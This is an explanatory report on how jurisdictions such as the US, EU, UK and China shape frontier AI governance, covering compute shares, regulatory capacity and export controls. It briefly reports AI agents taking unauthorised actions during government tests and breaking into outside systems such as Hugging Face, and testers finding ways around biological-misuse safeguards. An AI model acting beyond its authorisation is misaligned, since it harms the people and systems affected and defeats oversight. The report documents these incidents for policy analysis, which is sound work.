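# Which jurisdictions most shape frontier AI governance, and how their influence is measured

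## What does it mean for a jurisdiction to shape frontier AI governance?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that train them, called frontier developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in the United States, and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. Frontier AI governance consists of the rules and institutions that affect how these companies train, test, secure and release their models. Some rules are laws, which usually apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Others are voluntary codes or a company's own policies. A jurisdiction is any body that can make and enforce law over a territory, including countries, US states such as California, and the European Union.

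Many jurisdictions now write rules for frontier AI, but very few of them are home to a frontier developer. So it isn't obvious whose rules matter, or what it should mean for a jurisdiction's rules to matter.

### Where the developers and the chips are

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Those are the October 2026 estimates in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of figures from a research institute that works out national shares from customs records. An older pair of numbers still circulates. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, gives the United States about 75% and China 15% of global GPU cluster performance in May 2025. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that developers use to train and run models.)

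The 15% and 10% figures for China's share were calculated differently, so they don't show a decline. Both come from Epoch AI, but the 2025 figure compares the performance of known clusters at one moment, while the newer one adds up where chips have gone over several years. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses the cluster data, treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because little information about China's computing infrastructure is public. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (one unit is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip). Its median, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* arrives at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents by two separate methods, and includes chips that Chinese companies use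 remotely in other countries. ChinaTalk claims confidence in this estimate only to within an order of magnitude.

The size of the American lead is therefore pretty uncertain. Rodriguez, in *China's AI runs on American chips*, puts it at roughly 16 to 1, while Epoch's shares imply about 7 to 1. Its direction is less uncertain. The United States took about 78% of the capacity added worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch figures cited in a Hindi-language explainer from the news site ABP Live. The gap in models is much smaller than in chips. Rodriguez reports that, across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier.

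The same two countries lead in counts of notable models. The United States produced 59 in 2025 and China 35, according to *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index. The chapter's April edition listed 50 and 30, with five for South Korea and one each for Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. The counts probably differ because Epoch keeps adding models to the database behind both editions, but the ratio hardly changes. Comparisons between years are riskier. The April edition reports that releases fell in every major region from 2024 to 2025, yet Segal gives 40 American, 15 Chinese and three European models for 2024, which would imply growth in the United States and China. Segal's figures must come from an earlier version of the database.

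"Notable" is also a looser term than "frontier". Epoch's staff pick models by hand for advances in the state of the art, historical significance or high citation rates, and a model counts for a country if at least one author works at an institution there. Training compute is a narrower measure. Poleg adds up the compute estimates in the same database and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of the total.

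A chip's location, its owner and its user can fall under three different governments. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and some of their data centres are abroad. Epoch AI also says that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the top frontier labs. A country's share of chips helps show what its government could inspect or cut off, but it is a poor measure of how many frontier developers have to obey that government.

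### Five levers

A government has the most direct power over developers headquartered on its territory, because it can give them orders and reach the people who make their decisions. For example, China's government recently sent officials from its internet regulator and its economic planning commission to Chinese labs to discuss a possible limit on releases of the most advanced models, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*.

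A government can set conditions on access to its market even when the developer is foreign. For example, the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to any company that sells such a model in the EU, wherever the company has its offices. Whether companies then also change what they do outside Europe (the "Brussels effect") is a separate question. A government's leverage over a company is roughly proportional to how much its market is worth to that company. Segal points out that large AI firms could use similar leverage against weaker states by cutting them off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over regulation.

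A jurisdiction can also influence AI development at an earlier stage, by controlling its inputs. American export controls limit which AI chips and chipmaking technology can go to China. They hold back the Chinese chipmaker Huawei as well as the labs that want to buy from Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. A jurisdiction can have this kind of influence without having a frontier developer. Taiwan, for example, is home to TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip.

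A fourth lever is technical evaluation, in which government staff test models to learn what they would otherwise have to take on trust. The United Kingdom, which produced one notable model in 2025, funds its AI Security Institute to do this. The London think tank Chatham House notes that regulators mostly depend on developers' self-reporting or on voluntary agreements. A testing body without legal powers can therefore lose access to a model if the developer stops cooperating.

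Finally, a government can influence others through example and diplomacy, by passing a law that they copy or persuading them to join something. At the 2026 BRICS summit in New Delhi, Xi Jinping proposed an open-source AI community for the group's members, which The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) describes as an alternative to costly or proprietary Western systems. No one has to accept, so the effect depends entirely on what other governments and companies decide, which makes this form of influence the hardest of the five to trace.

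### Strength, capacity, influence and the value of one more person

Discussions of which country "matters" for AI governance tend to run together four things that come apart in practice.

A country's strength in AI consists of its developers, chips, researchers and capital, and many country rankings mostly measure this. Policy capacity consists of the legal powers, staff, money, technical access and political will its government has to make and enforce rules. The two can differ widely, as the United States and the United Kingdom show. By Delo's figures, the main American body for testing frontier models has $15 million a year and its British counterpart nearly $90 million, although American developers released 59 times as many notable models as British developers. (The American body is CAISSI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, which the government has renamed twice, according to WilmerHale's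 *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026).) These budgets are a crude measure of policy capacity because they leave out other tools, such as Washington's export licences and military contracts.

A government's capacity to shape frontier AI governance includes its political will as well as its means. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Amazon and Microsoft, treats willingness and ability as a single variable. Its reason is that companies have a great deal of room when a state wants control but lacks the means, and also when a state has the means but has credibly committed not to use them. For anyone who wants to change policy, though, it helps to know which of the two is missing, since more technical staff would not make up for a lack of political will. Congress, for example, has the legal power to bind every developer in the United States,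 but using it over a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks that would be pretty hard for a strong bill even after the large Democratic gains of November 2026.

Actual influence is the difference between what developers do and what they would have done without the law, test or speech in question. A government can have plenty of capacity but little influence if its law requires what companies were already doing. According to Chatham House, most major AI companies have agreed to follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The code's influence depends on how much of it they would have followed anyway, which can't be determined from a list of signatories. Influence can also mean preventing something, which leaves even less evidence.

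Somebody choosing a job or making a grant needs to know the value of one more person or one more dollar, which a measure of total influence doesn't show. That value depends on how much the extra effort changes the chance of a decision, and on how much that decision changes the outcome. A very influential government may already have hundreds of capable people working on its AI policy, so that the next one adds little. Or its one competent office may be short of a single engineer, in which case hiring one could add much more.

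### When a jurisdiction is pivotal

In voting theory, a voter is pivotal when her vote changes the result, given how everyone else votes. Similarly, a jurisdiction is pivotal for a specified outcome if its decision determines whether that outcome occurs, given what all the other jurisdictions decide.

The outcome has to be specific, such as "every American frontier developer submits new models to an outside test before release" rather than "safe AI". Whether a jurisdiction is pivotal also depends on what the others do, and since nobody knows that in advance, the practical question is how likely it is to be pivotal. People also use "pivotal" more loosely. CERRE, for example, writes that the EU is now in a "pivotal position" in the geopolitics of AI, and advises it to build a countermodel with middle powers such as Canada and Japan. That may be good advice, but checking whether the EU is pivotal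 in the strict sense requires naming the outcome that its decision would change.

Some outcomes require a particular jurisdiction's consent. The clearest case is an enforceable treaty on frontier AI that binds both leading powers, the United States and China, because either government can block it by refusing to join. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry through international agreements when it can choose to regulate at home, and that China cannot accept inspections that open confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to outsiders. Donald Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

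In other cases, one jurisdiction can produce the outcome on its own. No federal law requires American developers to report safety incidents to the government, and Congress could create that duty without any other country's agreement. Such outcomes are usually narrow. A reporting law would do little about a model that a Chinese company trains and releases in China.

Most jurisdictions only make most outcomes more or less likely, and are neither necessary nor sufficient for them. For example, a British test result might make an American rule somewhat more likely.

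A jurisdiction can be necessary or sufficient for an outcome without being pivotal. If a treaty requires both American and Chinese consent and China has already refused, American consent does not change the outcome. Similarly, a jurisdiction that could have secured an outcome alone makes no difference if other governments have already secured it.

Suppose country A is home to every leading AI developer, while countries B and C have no developers but large markets. A can require by law that developers submit each new model to an outside test before releasing it anywhere. B and C can each make the test a condition of sale. The developers would leave one of those markets rather than change their procedures, but they cannot afford to lose both. They will therefore submit to the test if A requires it, or if B and C both do.

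| Who requires the test | Do the developers test? | Who is pivotal |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | No | A |
| B | No | A and C |
| C | No | A and B |
| B and C | Yes | B and C |
| A | Yes | A |
| A and B | Yes | A |
| A and C | Yes | A |
| A, B and C | Yes | Nobody |

A's action is sufficient in every row, but A is not pivotal when B and C have both acted. In the last row, any of the three could repeal its law without changing the outcome, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero. It would still be odd to conclude that the three laws together did nothing.

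Now suppose A has a 20% chance of requiring the test, B 50% and C 80%, and that they decide independently. A is pivotal unless B and C both act, so its chance of being pivotal is 1 − (0.5 × 0.8), or 60%. B is pivotal when C acts and A does not, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. C is pivotal when B acts and A does not, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. B, which has no developers and cannot produce the outcome alone, is therefore slightly more likely to be pivotal than A. But if A's chance of acting rises to 60% and nothing about B or C changes, B's chance of being pivotal drops to 32% and C's to 20%.

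We can use the same numbers to calculate how much a change in one country's chance of acting affects the overall odds. Suppose a fourth country publishes test results that raise A's chance of acting from 20% to 25%. The overall chance that the developers test then rises from 52% to 55%. This three-point gain is the five-point increase in A multiplied by the 60% chance that A is pivotal. Raising B's chance by five points instead would add 3.2 points, but a five-point increase may be far harder to achieve in one country than in the other.

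The example's least realistic assumption is probably that A and B act independently, since governments watch one another. B has more influence than its 64% suggests if its law makes A more inclined to act, and less if A resists because it sees the test as a foreign attack on its companies.

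## How do governments compare in their capacity to regulate frontier AI?

The countries in that example could get a test done just by requiring one. A real government also needs people who can run the test, access to the model before it goes on sale, and a way to make the developer act on the result. Few governments have all of these in one office, and the best-known AI bodies have quite different strengths.

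Five measures cover most of the differences between governments: an agency's legal power over developers, its technical staff, its budget, its access to models before release, and its record of using its powers.

### Who can give a developer orders

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the clearest legal power. It alone can enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order a model off the European market and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* goes through these powers article by article.

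The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body founded in 2023, tests the same companies' models but cannot order the companies to do anything. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AISI "is not a regulator". No other British office has that power either, because the UK has no law on the safety of frontier AI.

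CAISSI, the American testing body, is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. Most writing about it uses an earlier name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It has relied on voluntary agreements for access to models, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of these in August 2024.

Other US government offices have much stronger powers than CAISI, the country's testing body, which has no legal power. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, transcribed in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one speaker said that Donald Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to make two of its most capable models, Mythos and Fable, unavailable to anyone without US citizenship. This is a single politician's account of another government's order, so it needs some caution. If it is roughly right, the US government can restrict a frontier model within hours.

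A 2025 California law divides oversight of frontier AI between two agencies. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which mainly handles disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, and the attorney general can sue companies that break the law. Neither agency is a testing body, so most of what they know about a model comes from the company that built it.

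Of the five governments compared here, only China's routinely clears AI models before launch. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. The regulator counted 302 completed filings by the end of 2024. But the assessment deals largely with what a chatbot tells its users, including on political subjects, so a model can pass even a strict version of it and still be dangerous in other ways.

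Chinese officials can probably also ask for more than the filing rules specify. CERRE describes China's private AI companies as effectively subordinate to the state's objectives. An official who visits a lab to discuss its release plans may not need to cite a specific legal provision.

### Staff and money

Staff numbers for the EU AI Office vary a lot, mainly because they count different things. The European Commission's website gives more than 125, a figure that dates back to at least 2025. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* used it that year and reported a plan to recruit another 35 people by the end of the year. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, later told the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. So the Office has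 grown, though apparently by less than planned.

Most of those people do not examine frontier models. The Office has six units, including one that works on excellence in AI and robotics. Virkkunen put the AI Safety unit at over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, from late July 2026, gives a figure of 36 for the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. The numbers might differ because some staff left or because one count excludes some kinds of contract. Either way, about 40 is the right figure to compare with the staff of a testing institute.

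A second unit handles regulation and compliance. Together the two employed 71 people in the summer of 2026, and the Commission expected to add about 40 posts across both during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. That would bring the total to about 110. The think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission in a May 2026 letter that the Office's resources were not keeping up with its tasks.

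The Office can also draw on outside experts. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that its Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts, who advise the Office and can alert it to risks but are not on its staff. The same announcement names Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as Lead Scientific Adviser, with model testing among his subjects. The Commission had advertised in late 2024 for a senior scientific adviser on general-purpose AI. Euronews (2025) found that the recruitment was still unfinished the following May, less than three months before the first duties for these models took effect.

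In early 2025, the UK's AISI had a large staffing lead over the EU. An article in the European Business Review compared about 30 AI Office staff working on the AI Act with more than 150 people at AISI, and complained that one country had five times the EU's capacity without having a law to implement. The EU figure has since more than doubled. The UK figure is nearly two years old, so the current ratio is unknown.

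It isn't obvious how many people a government needs to regulate frontier AI. There are few frontier developers, which should help a small team. CERRE notes that a concentrated industry is easier for a state to monitor, but that a handful of very powerful companies can also bargain with the state on more equal terms and may end up capturing it. Forty specialists could probably read everything that five or six companies send them, but independently testing each new model for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control is a much bigger job.

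Budgets are harder to compare than staff. Delo's figures for AISI and CAISSI come from a newspaper commentary, not official accounts. The British government has since announced another £120 million for AISI and £100 million for a new AI biosecurity laboratory (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*), but the £120 million can't be added to AISI's annual budget without knowing how many years it covers. The AI Office's spending is hard to separate out because it is part of a larger Commission department.

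| Body | Legal power over developers | Staff | Budget | Access to models before release | Record of using powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Can demand information, evaluate, restrict or recall models, and fine | More than 140, with over 40 in the AI Safety unit (2026, before August); 36 in the evaluation unit by another count (July 2026) | Unconfirmed | Can compel access since August 2026; lawyers dispute how far this reaches before release | First formal requests on 24 August 2026; no breach finding or sanction by October 2026 |
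| UK AISI | None | More than 150 (early 2025) | Nearly $90 million a year (2026), plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | Voluntary; more than 30 models tested by April 2026, before or after release | No powers to use |
| CAISSI (US) | None of its own | Unconfirmed | $15 million a year (2026) | Voluntary agreements since August 2024 | No powers to use |
| California's Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | Developers must report incidents; the attorney general can sue | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | No routine access | Unconfirmed |
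| Cyberspace Administration of China | Public services need its clearance | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Compulsory assessment before public launch since August 2023 | 302 completed filings by the end of 2024 |

A figure marked "unconfirmed" may still be above zero. The Chinese regulator in particular is a large organisation, and its local branches do some of the work on filings.

### AISI: expertise without power

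AISI gets models because companies agree to provide them. In May 2024, when AISI was six months old, a Commons committee expressed "major concern" that it could not get access to developers' future models, according to Research Professional News. Its access seems to have improved a great deal since then. In an April 2026 written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI had tested over 30 models. In June a minister told the Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations that had access to both Mythos and Fable before their release.

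These are the government's claims about its own institute, and some are vaguer than they look. Another ministerial statement, also published by Westminster Brief, describes AISI as one of the only labs in the world to have "engaged with" every frontier company before deployment, but a company could engage with AISI without giving it much to test. Still, developers have not shut AISI out, as some had feared they would.

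Companies have an incentive to cooperate because they get free skilled testers and probably some goodwill from a government whose market they want. But that incentive can weaken, and access may not be entirely the company's decision. If Trump did order Anthropic to cut off everyone without US citizenship, AISI's access to an American model depends on the US government as well as the developer.

In July 2026, AISI reported that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) had taken unauthorised actions during its capability tests. It recorded nineteen such actions across ten evaluation runs, according to Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They group AISI's account with reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published at around the same time, and describe all three as cases of agents acting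 against real systems and people.

The nineteen actions AISI counted in ten runs can't be turned into a failure rate without the total number of runs it examined. That total can make a large difference to the rate. Anthropic found three incidents in which its models had got into other organisations' systems, but it searched more than 140,000 evaluation runs, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. The two counts also can't be ranked against each other, because one agent can take several unsanctioned actions in a single run and AISI was not necessarily counting break-ins.

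The July findings show that AISI can learn about dangerous behaviour without waiting for a company to report it, because its own staff run the models. The incidents happened during government tests, so a testing body needs secure facilities as well as skilled testers.

It is harder to find out whether developers change anything as a result. Narayan said in the answer that AISI assesses companies' safeguards and suggests mitigations, but not how many suggestions the companies accept. The best evidence comes from the companies. OpenAI said in September 2025 that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of ways around the biological-misuse safeguards in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and that some of them had led to engineering fixes. It also said that CAISI, as the American body was then called, had found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI closed within one business day. Anthropic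 reported the same month that the British and American testers had found weaknesses in the filters that block dangerous requests, and that it had restructured its safeguards in response to one of these findings.

AISI has some influence, but how much is uncertain. The companies chose which episodes to publish, and they might have found some of the vulnerabilities themselves a few weeks later. More importantly, a company would want these fixes anyway, since OpenAI has no interest in a product that strangers can hijack. None of the fixes required a company to give up a launch it was counting on, which is what a tester without legal power would have the most trouble getting a company to do.

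The Commons committee's main criticism is that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that a developer will act when its own safety assessment differs from the government's. Developers told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them, according to the summary of the evidence in the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. If AISI thinks a model is too dangerous and its developer disagrees, the developer can still release it.

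British ministers once agreed with an earlier Commons committee that AI needed its own legislation. They promised to consult shortly on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, and to give AISI a basis in statute (Society for Computers & Law, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*). But when asked in October 2025 whether AISI would get binding regulatory functions, Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

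When governments regulate AI at the point of use, a medical regulator might oversee AI in medicine and a financial regulator might oversee AI in banks. This makes sense for an unreliable diagnostic tool. It makes much less sense for a dangerous capability that a model acquires in training and brings to every product built on it, because no sectoral regulator is responsible for the model itself.

Ministers had not changed their position by June 2026. A government speaker in the Lords pointed to a "regulating for growth" Bill, which would let companies try out new products in supervised "sandboxes" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In November the Commons committee asked instead for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator, separate from AISI, that could pause high-risk training and prohibit a model's deployment. The committee acknowledges that most leading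 developers are headquartered beyond the UK's legal reach. A British regulator could still set conditions for selling in Britain, though a developer might prefer to leave a market of that size rather than meet them.

On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI was approaching the point where it could improve itself without human control. According to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, he announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and called for international agreement on safety. He asked the companies to be transparent, but did not require it, and offered them AISI's help with evaluation. AISI had briefed him on the risks in a letter dated 29 November, and he had the letter published the next day, which is some evidence of AISI's standing inside government.

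Parliament should be able to question an adviser with that much access to ministers easily, but one of its committees had trouble arranging a meeting with AISI. In September, the chair of what was then the Business and Trade Committee complained to AISI's director that a meeting requested in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that the date AISI then proposed fell in a recess. The letter called the meeting central to the committee's inquiry (Business and Trade Committee, 2026).

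### The AI Office: power without much sight

By contrast, The Next Web reports that the AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some frontier models in the months before the office's enforcement powers began. These included Mythos, which AISI had seen before release.

The episode is consistent with the view that developers give access to friendly testers and withhold it from regulators, but it does not establish it. The AI Office could not yet compel anyone to provide access, and Anthropic had offered Mythos to another EU body, its cybersecurity agency. AISI also had a head start of several months on the AI Office, so some of its advantage may just reflect longer working relationships. The next model that causes similar concern would be a better test, because the Office can now require access.

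Companies have a legal duty to report incidents, but the Office has not always been the first to know. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026, Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Virkkunen said in November that companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. On 6 November the Office therefore asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A reporting duty is of limited use when the company hasn't noticed the incident.

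The Office's record is too short to judge. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and by October the Commission had neither found a breach nor imposed a sanction. It prefers to begin with technical discussions and to use formal powers only if these fail. After four months, outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an absence of fines means that companies are complying, that the Office is being lenient, or that it lacks the staff to build a case.

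Specialists and officials also disagree about how early the Office's power begins. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Some specialists think the Act doesn't cover the July incidents at all, but a Commission official told Euronews that it can apply if a model escapes from its test environment and affects the EU market, according to Hardwareluxx. The Office's authority is therefore least certain before a model's release, when AISI does much of its most useful work.

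### Why the strengths do not add up

A strength in one of the five measures often can't make up for a weakness in another, so comparing these bodies by adding up their scores could be misleading.

Suppose an institute finds 80% of the serious flaws in new models but has no legal power. Developers fix 90% of the flaws it reports when the fix is cheap, but 20% when the fix would delay a launch. A regulator in another country can order any fix, but it has few evaluators and finds only 20% of the flaws.

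| | Cheap flaws fixed | Costly flaws fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Institute without power | 72% | 16% |
| Regulator with few evaluators | 20% | 20% |
| Institute's evaluators with regulator's power | 80% | 80% |

The institute is far better than the regulator at getting flaws fixed when the fix is cheap, and slightly worse when it is costly. More evaluators would barely help the institute with the costly flaws, because developers would fix only 20% of them even if it found every one. Further legal powers would not help the regulator, since it can already order any fix, but doubling the share of flaws it finds would double the share it gets fixed.

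The numbers are invented, but the pattern fits the UK's AISI and the EU's AI Office fairly well. AISI's known successes are fixes that companies were glad to make, and it has no way to make companies accept changes they oppose. The AI Office could do so, provided it knew which changes to require. The AI Office would therefore probably gain more than AISI from another good evaluator, while AISI would gain more from a new legal power.

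A regulator with few evaluators may mistakenly hold back a harmless model, or approve a dangerous one because the developer's safety documents are well written. A testing body that can't issue orders has an incentive to soften its published findings so that companies keep giving it access.

Combining the two functions also has a drawback, because a company that shows its weaknesses to a friendly tester may become more guarded if the same tester can fine it. That is a decent argument for the Commons committee's plan to keep the new regulator separate from AISI, but separation solves only part of the problem. Companies will treat the two as one body if AISI passes everything it learns to the regulator, yet the regulator will need its own evaluators if AISI shares nothing. In the EU, the AI Office can commission independent experts to evaluate a model, though someone in the Office still has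 to choose the right questions and understand the answers.

In the United States, CAISI tests models for the federal government, while California's emergency office receives incident reports under state law. As a result, a warning from one government does not automatically lead to enforcement by the other.

The share of flaws a regulator finds depends on which flaws it looks for. China's internet regulator would score near the top on a simple points table because it can examine a service before launch and refuse to clear it. But if its tests are mostly about forbidden answers, it could be very good at catching those and still miss nearly every model that can plan a cyberattack.

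## Is the United States the one jurisdiction that decides the outcome?

The case for treating the United States as the one pivotal jurisdiction has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Most leading frontier developers have their headquarters there.
2. Only a developer's home government can readily force it to change how it develops a model, as opposed to how it sells one.
3. The US government controls exports of AI chips and has national security powers that reach companies abroad.
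4. It can retaliate against foreign governments whose rules it dislikes.
5. Therefore, American decisions determine the rules for frontier AI.

All four premises are about what the US government can do. Concluding from them what will happen also requires assuming that the government will use its powers and that decisions elsewhere won't change the result. These two assumptions are much weaker than the premises, which hold up fairly well.

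### Orders to developers at home

Most leading developers are American, but how much the United States can decide alone depends on the outcome in question. Chinese companies don't affect whether OpenAI reports its safety incidents, but they matter a lot if the aim is to keep every company in the world from releasing a model with some dangerous skill. Chinese models follow American ones so closely that an American ban might delay the skill's arrival by only half a year if Chinese developers carried on as before. The delay could be longer, because Chinese developers probably learn something from each American release.

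The US government also has little financial leverage over American AI developers. It spent about $3.3 billion on AI research outside defence in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Segal, while private American investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024. If it wants companies to do something costly, it mostly has to order or threaten them.

The United States can decide the outcome. The House of Lords heard a broadly accurate account of a sudden US order to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) times the order at 5:21pm on 12 June. The order barred foreign users, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't easily separate foreign users from American ones at that scale, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everybody (S&P Global, 2026).

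*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards that Amazon had found. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an anonymous senior official blamed the company's response to the problem. The government never published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who was right.

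This is strong evidence of power over a model that is already on sale, but weaker evidence of power over development, because the order restricted who could use the models, not how Anthropic trained them. The order's lasting effect on access also seems small, since the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 went back on general sale and Mythos 5 went only to vetted American organisations, but Anthropic had not released Mythos 5 widely before the order either, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). The order may have led to better safeguards, since Gold reports that Anthropic worked with officials on risks that neither side has disclosed.

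Congress could regulate training directly. A foreign regulator would find this harder, but its conditions on sale can sometimes affect how models are trained, since a company may not want to train a separate model for each market.

A home government's power can also work against safety. In March 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over the use of its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to The National (2026), the company had refused to remove protections from its technology. Anthropic challenged the label in two courts. A federal judge paused it, but an appeals court declined to do so in a separate case. The US government can therefore put a developer under great pressure and still not get what it wants, which may be fewer restrictions.

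### How export controls reach foreign companies

In October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted China's access to AI chips, as Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) recounts. An American company such as Nvidia needs a licence from BIS to sell a controlled chip to a Chinese buyer. The foreign direct product rule extends this requirement to certain chips made abroad with American software or equipment, which lets Washington restrict what Taiwan's TSMC makes for Chinese customers.

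The controls also cover knowledge. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, according to Lawfare. BIS can add a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation, by sending a company a private "is informed" letter. Before it sent one to Anthropic, BIS had used these letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. It is unclear whether the law covers the Anthropic case. Harvard Law Review calls it an unsettled question whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt.

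The chip controls appear to have limited China's supply of computing power without leaving its developers far behind. Nobody knows how large the American lead in chips or models would be without the controls. Official sales figures can't show this, because they leave out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Smuggling alone makes a large difference to the American lead over China in computing power. Based on Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips, perfect enforcement would have made that lead nearly 11 to 1 instead of 7 to 1, assuming that Chinese companies found no replacements.

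BIS has asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. But by July 2026 it had added no companies to its export blacklist since the previous October, the longest gap since 2008, according to a Center for Strategic and International Studies count cited by S&P Global. With more money for inspectors, BIS may catch more smugglers, but that won't help much against buyers it has never listed.

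Even well-enforced chip controls limit how much a Chinese developer can train, but the developer still decides how to test and release its models. A company with fewer chips might spend less of its computing power on safety tests. The US government could try to trade chips for safety commitments, but it would then have to let China buy more chips. Blocking more sales now also leaves fewer that it could threaten to cut off later.

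### Can Washington stop other governments from regulating?

American officials openly oppose international rules for AI. At the AI summit in India in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, called for rejecting global governance in favour of national "AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The clearest precedent for the United States punishing a country over a rule, rather than only opposing it, is a tax dispute. In June 2025, Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large technology companies, and Canada dropped the tax within days.

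In a dispute over AI rules, the United States could threaten to withhold chips or models as well as trade. The June order showed how quickly a government could carry out such a threat, though it wasn't a response to any foreign regulation. Customers in allied countries lost access to two models on the same evening as everyone else.

American opposition has not stopped the European Union, which began enforcing its rules for general-purpose models less than two months after that order. Fear of American retaliation may make the Commission slower to impose fines, but such a delay would be hard to distinguish from one caused by ordinary caution or a shortage of staff.

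Retaliation would also hurt American developers, who depend on customers abroad. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to supply its Claude models to 50,000 employees of Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company, across 56 countries. Such a customer has good reason to find a second supplier if the US government can cut off the first. Segal warns that if the government politicises its relationship with AI companies, foreign partners may distrust American AI and adopt less of it. Frequent use of the threat could therefore make it less effective.

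### Voluntary review, with a threat behind it

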